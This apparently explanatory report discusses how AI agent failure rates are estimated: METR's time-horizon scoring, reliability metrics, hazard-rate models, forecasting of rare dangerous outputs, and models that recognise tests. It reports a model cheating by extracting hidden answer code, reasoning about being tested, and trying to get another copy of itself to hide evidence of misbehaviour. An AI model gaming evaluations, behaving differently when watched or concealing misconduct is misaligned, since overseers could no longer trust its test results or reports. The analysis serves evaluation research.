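Estimating the failure rate in deployment would require incident counts and exposure from ordinary use, but Pan and colleagues observe that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. AISI's figures are still useful for planning similar tests. If about a fifth of runs with one model led to unsanctioned actions, evaluators have good reason to restrict internet access.

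### How METR's scoring changes its estimate

Another evaluation from the same summer depended heavily on the definition of failure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a person needs for the task. METR runs an agent on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

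S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

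| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The scoring of the disputed attempts therefore changes the result by a factor of at least 24. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most, and there were few to begin with. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

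The time horizon measures task length, not mean time between failures. The 11.3 hours are hours of human work, which an agent might finish in much less time. Most failures are also harmless, since the agent has only failed to solve the task. An agent that gives up on every difficult task would have a short time horizon but might never create a hazard, while one with a time horizon of several weeks could still delete something important every day.

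A count of hazardous failures would treat cheating differently from all three methods. If an agent breaks into a file that it has no permission to read, the count would depend on what the file contained and what could have followed, regardless of whether the agent then solved the task. A single run could therefore count as both a successful task and a hazardous failure. Reading an answer key inside a sealed test environment might fall below the severity threshold, but reading a customer's passwords would not.

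### Metrics for agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour that a success rate leaves out. They draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to define twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same |
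| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy remains after tool faults, changes in data format or rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How many tasks involve no rule violation, and how severe the violations are |

If p is the proportion of runs that succeed on a task, the outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability.

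Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

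Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording. The models' stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA it did not become noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

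These metrics help a company compare agents, but none of them is a rate of hazardous failures. The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that an average cannot hide rare disasters, but the safety score has the same weakness. It is better to report the frequency of violations separately for each level of severity.

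The tests are also too small to demonstrate a low failure rate. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs. Even if an agent had no severe violations and every run were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of severe violations would be about 2.3% per run. A language model also checked the runs for violations, so the bound depends on that model detecting them.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

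The constant-rate model from hardware has been applied to agents too. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. The probability of success is then exp(−λt), and METR's time horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is

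T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of 8.7 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 52 seconds.

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake. His model fitted METR's early data fairly well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25.

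In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), in which s sets the timescale and k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. He found k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon of the agent in the example would be 31 seconds instead of 8.7 minutes. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

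The apparent fall in the failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on half the tasks and 2 per hour on the other half. It succeeds on 52% of one-hour tasks, 42% of two-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 52% at one hour would give only 27% at two hours and 7% at four. The overall failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though the rate within each task is constant.

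*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that METR's curves cannot distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task might. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed (42% in the example). If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same probability of success is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter than two hours.

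This test gave no evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. It suggested a rising rate for five leading models in the older of two datasets. In the newer dataset, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The test also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent given the task's difficulty, and that difficulty is unrelated to length. Zhao cannot verify either assumption, and a rising rate could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting.

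Varying the length of the same kind of task gives more direct evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does this with 10,664 runs and reports that success follows a "geometric law", as it would if the chance of failure per step were constant. With a 1% chance of failure per step, for example, an agent would complete 37% of 100-step tasks. Success declined most steeply on tasks where one wrong edit near the start spoiled every later step. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, so a half-life measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

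None of these analyses counts hazardous actions. If AISI is right that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards forbidden methods, hazardous actions may be more common late in a run that is going badly. An hourly rate measured on short, easy tasks would then be too low for long, difficult ones.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A chatbot that gives ten million responses a day and fails on one in ten million will fail about once a day. Measuring such a low rate directly requires testing a very large number of responses, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it from smaller samples.

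*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early attempt at this with very small models. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a particular token would be the model's first choice on randomly generated prompts, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

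Some of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling to make the rare token more likely. Others recorded the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and extrapolated to rarer ones. One of these split each set of values into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, so that n real samples gave n² artificial ones. Its estimate is accurate only if the two parts are also independent. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling worked better overall. Wu and Hilton still see value in extrapolation, because importance sampling is likely to fail if it cannot find any prompt that produces the rare output.

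*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with methods that search a model's internal values for the rare event. Searching the text is harder because words cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured, for each test query, the probability that a commercial model would produce a particular dangerous output, which is q(x) in the formula above. They converted this probability to a score, −ln(−ln q). Statistical theory suggests that the highest score in a sample should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

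Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a q of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a q of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. If users send 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one of them to produce the dangerous output about once in 60 attempts, even though no test query did so more than once in 10,000 attempts.

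Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

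Risk also accumulates across queries that individually look safe. If 100,000 queries each have a probability q of 10⁻⁵ of producing a dangerous output, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts of this combined probability were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test queries.

These errors might be acceptable for deciding whether a model needs more work, but they are large for a claim about a failure rate. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers adapted their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive.

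### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. This is a safe assumption for a relay, but a language model may detect signs of a test in its instructions or surroundings and respond differently. METR observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose an agent takes a hazardous action in one of every 1,000 ordinary runs, but in one of every 100,000 runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 1.09×10⁻⁴ per run, about a ninth of the true rate. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true rate, and running more tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. Reweighting the results cannot correct the error in this second case, because the evaluator has no runs that the agent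 treated as real.

Test runs can also overstate how often the same agents would attack a target that they recognised as real, since an agent might attack a target because it treats it as fictional. AISI describes the evidence on this from its July runs as mixed, and cannot yet say to what extent it happened.

A good result is also harder to interpret if models can recognise tests. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model behaves well only in tests. Such a model would certainly pass, while any other model would have a 50% chance of passing. If the model passes, the probability that it behaves well only in tests rises to 9.5%. For a similar reason, METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would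 also notice more serious problems.

Evaluators can partly solve this problem by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They can compare the failure rate in runs where this reasoning mentions a test with the rate in runs where it doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning could teach the model to leave such remarks out. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning.

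Evaluators can also study the model in ordinary work. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and shared the incidents it found with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If the number of tasks were also recorded, such monitoring could give an incident rate for that kind of work. METR says that a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
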